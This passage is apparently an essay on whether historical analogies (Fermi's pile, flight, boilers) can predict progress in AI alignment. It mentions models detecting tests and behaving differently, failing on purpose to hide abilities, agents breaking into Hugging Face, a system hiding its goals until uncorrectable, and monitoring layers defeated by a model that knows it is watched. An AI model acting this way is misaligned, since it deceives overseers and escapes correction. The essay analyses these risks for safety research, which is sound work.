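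The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in the 1960s that an analogy is sound only if the features two things share are causally connected, in the known case, to the feature being predicted. The two things must also not differ in any way essential to that connection. A shared red colour, for example, is no reason to expect a tomato to move as fast as a car, because the colour does not affect the car's speed. Paul Bartha similarly asks for an explicit link between the features in the known case and some reason to think that the same link could hold in the new one. John Norton doubts that any general rule is enough, and holds that a particular fact has to justify each analogy. Galileo could infer mountains on the Moon from its changing shadows because light casts shadows there as it does on Earth.

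By these standards, Yudkowsky's analogy is better than Olah's scale. In Yudkowsky's cases, experts judged how far away a result was by how hard the work felt with the tools they had. AI researchers judge in the same way, which is a reason to expect the same mistake. No comparable fact connects the effort that went into rockets with the effort that alignment needs. The marks on Olah's scale give people a convenient way to state their opinions, but they are not evidence for any of those opinions.

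### Where AI differs

Fermi's pile satisfies Hesse's conditions unusually well, because the physics that governed a small stack also governed a large one. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, stresses how much depended on knowing that physics. On the final day Fermi predicted that the radioactivity would climb without levelling off, which had not happened in any smaller stack. It then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000-fold. He also knew that if k rose another 0.65 percent or so, the reaction would no longer depend on the delayed neutrons that made it slow enough to control. Yudkowsky and Soares think people are very far from understanding AI that well.

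AI capabilities have a clear threshold only for certain tasks, such as writing a proof that Lean accepts, and alignment has no agreed threshold. No number marks the arrival of AGI. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that there will be no single AGI moment, because one system can be at graduate level in one subject and at a schoolchild's level in another.

Unlike uranium, a language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This makes alignment audits hard to trust. It matters less for tests of capability, because a correct proof is correct whatever produced it. A failure is less reliable evidence than a success, however, since a model could fail on purpose to hide an ability. Biologists and computer security experts are more used to this problem than aircraft designers, because bacteria evolve resistance to drugs and attackers study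 the defences they face.

Failures in capability research usually do little harm, since a wrong proof wastes some computing time and the model tries again. Alignment failures have been survivable so far, and companies have learned from them. OpenAI could investigate the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July because the agents did not stop the company from doing so. Boiler makers also learned from explosions, each of which killed a limited number of people. In Hubinger's worst case, a capable system hides its goals until nobody can correct it, and nobody could investigate afterwards. Even good theory can miss something important. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb treated one form of lithium in its fuel as inert, and the explosion was three times as large as they had predicted.

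Capabilities research most resembles the pile in how well small results predict large ones. A model's average error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as developers add data and computing power, so they can forecast that error for a large model from small ones. They are much worse at forecasting which skills will appear. *how likely does Anthropic think each is?*, by a critic of Anthropic's strategy, argues that the company's case for building larger models rests partly on expecting to be surprised by them, which is risky if deception can appear abruptly. For alignment, the record is short and mixed, since some of the methods that Anthropic's agents devised still worked on larger models and another did not.

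Alignment may not need a breakthrough as flight did. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* argues that no "magic" insight will solve it and that developers will need many layers of protection, as in other kinds of safety work. Aviation became safe this way. If three layers each miss 10 percent of failures, and they do so for unrelated reasons, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent, get past all three. But if a model can tell that it is being watched, and all three layers depend on watching it, as many as 10 percent could get through.
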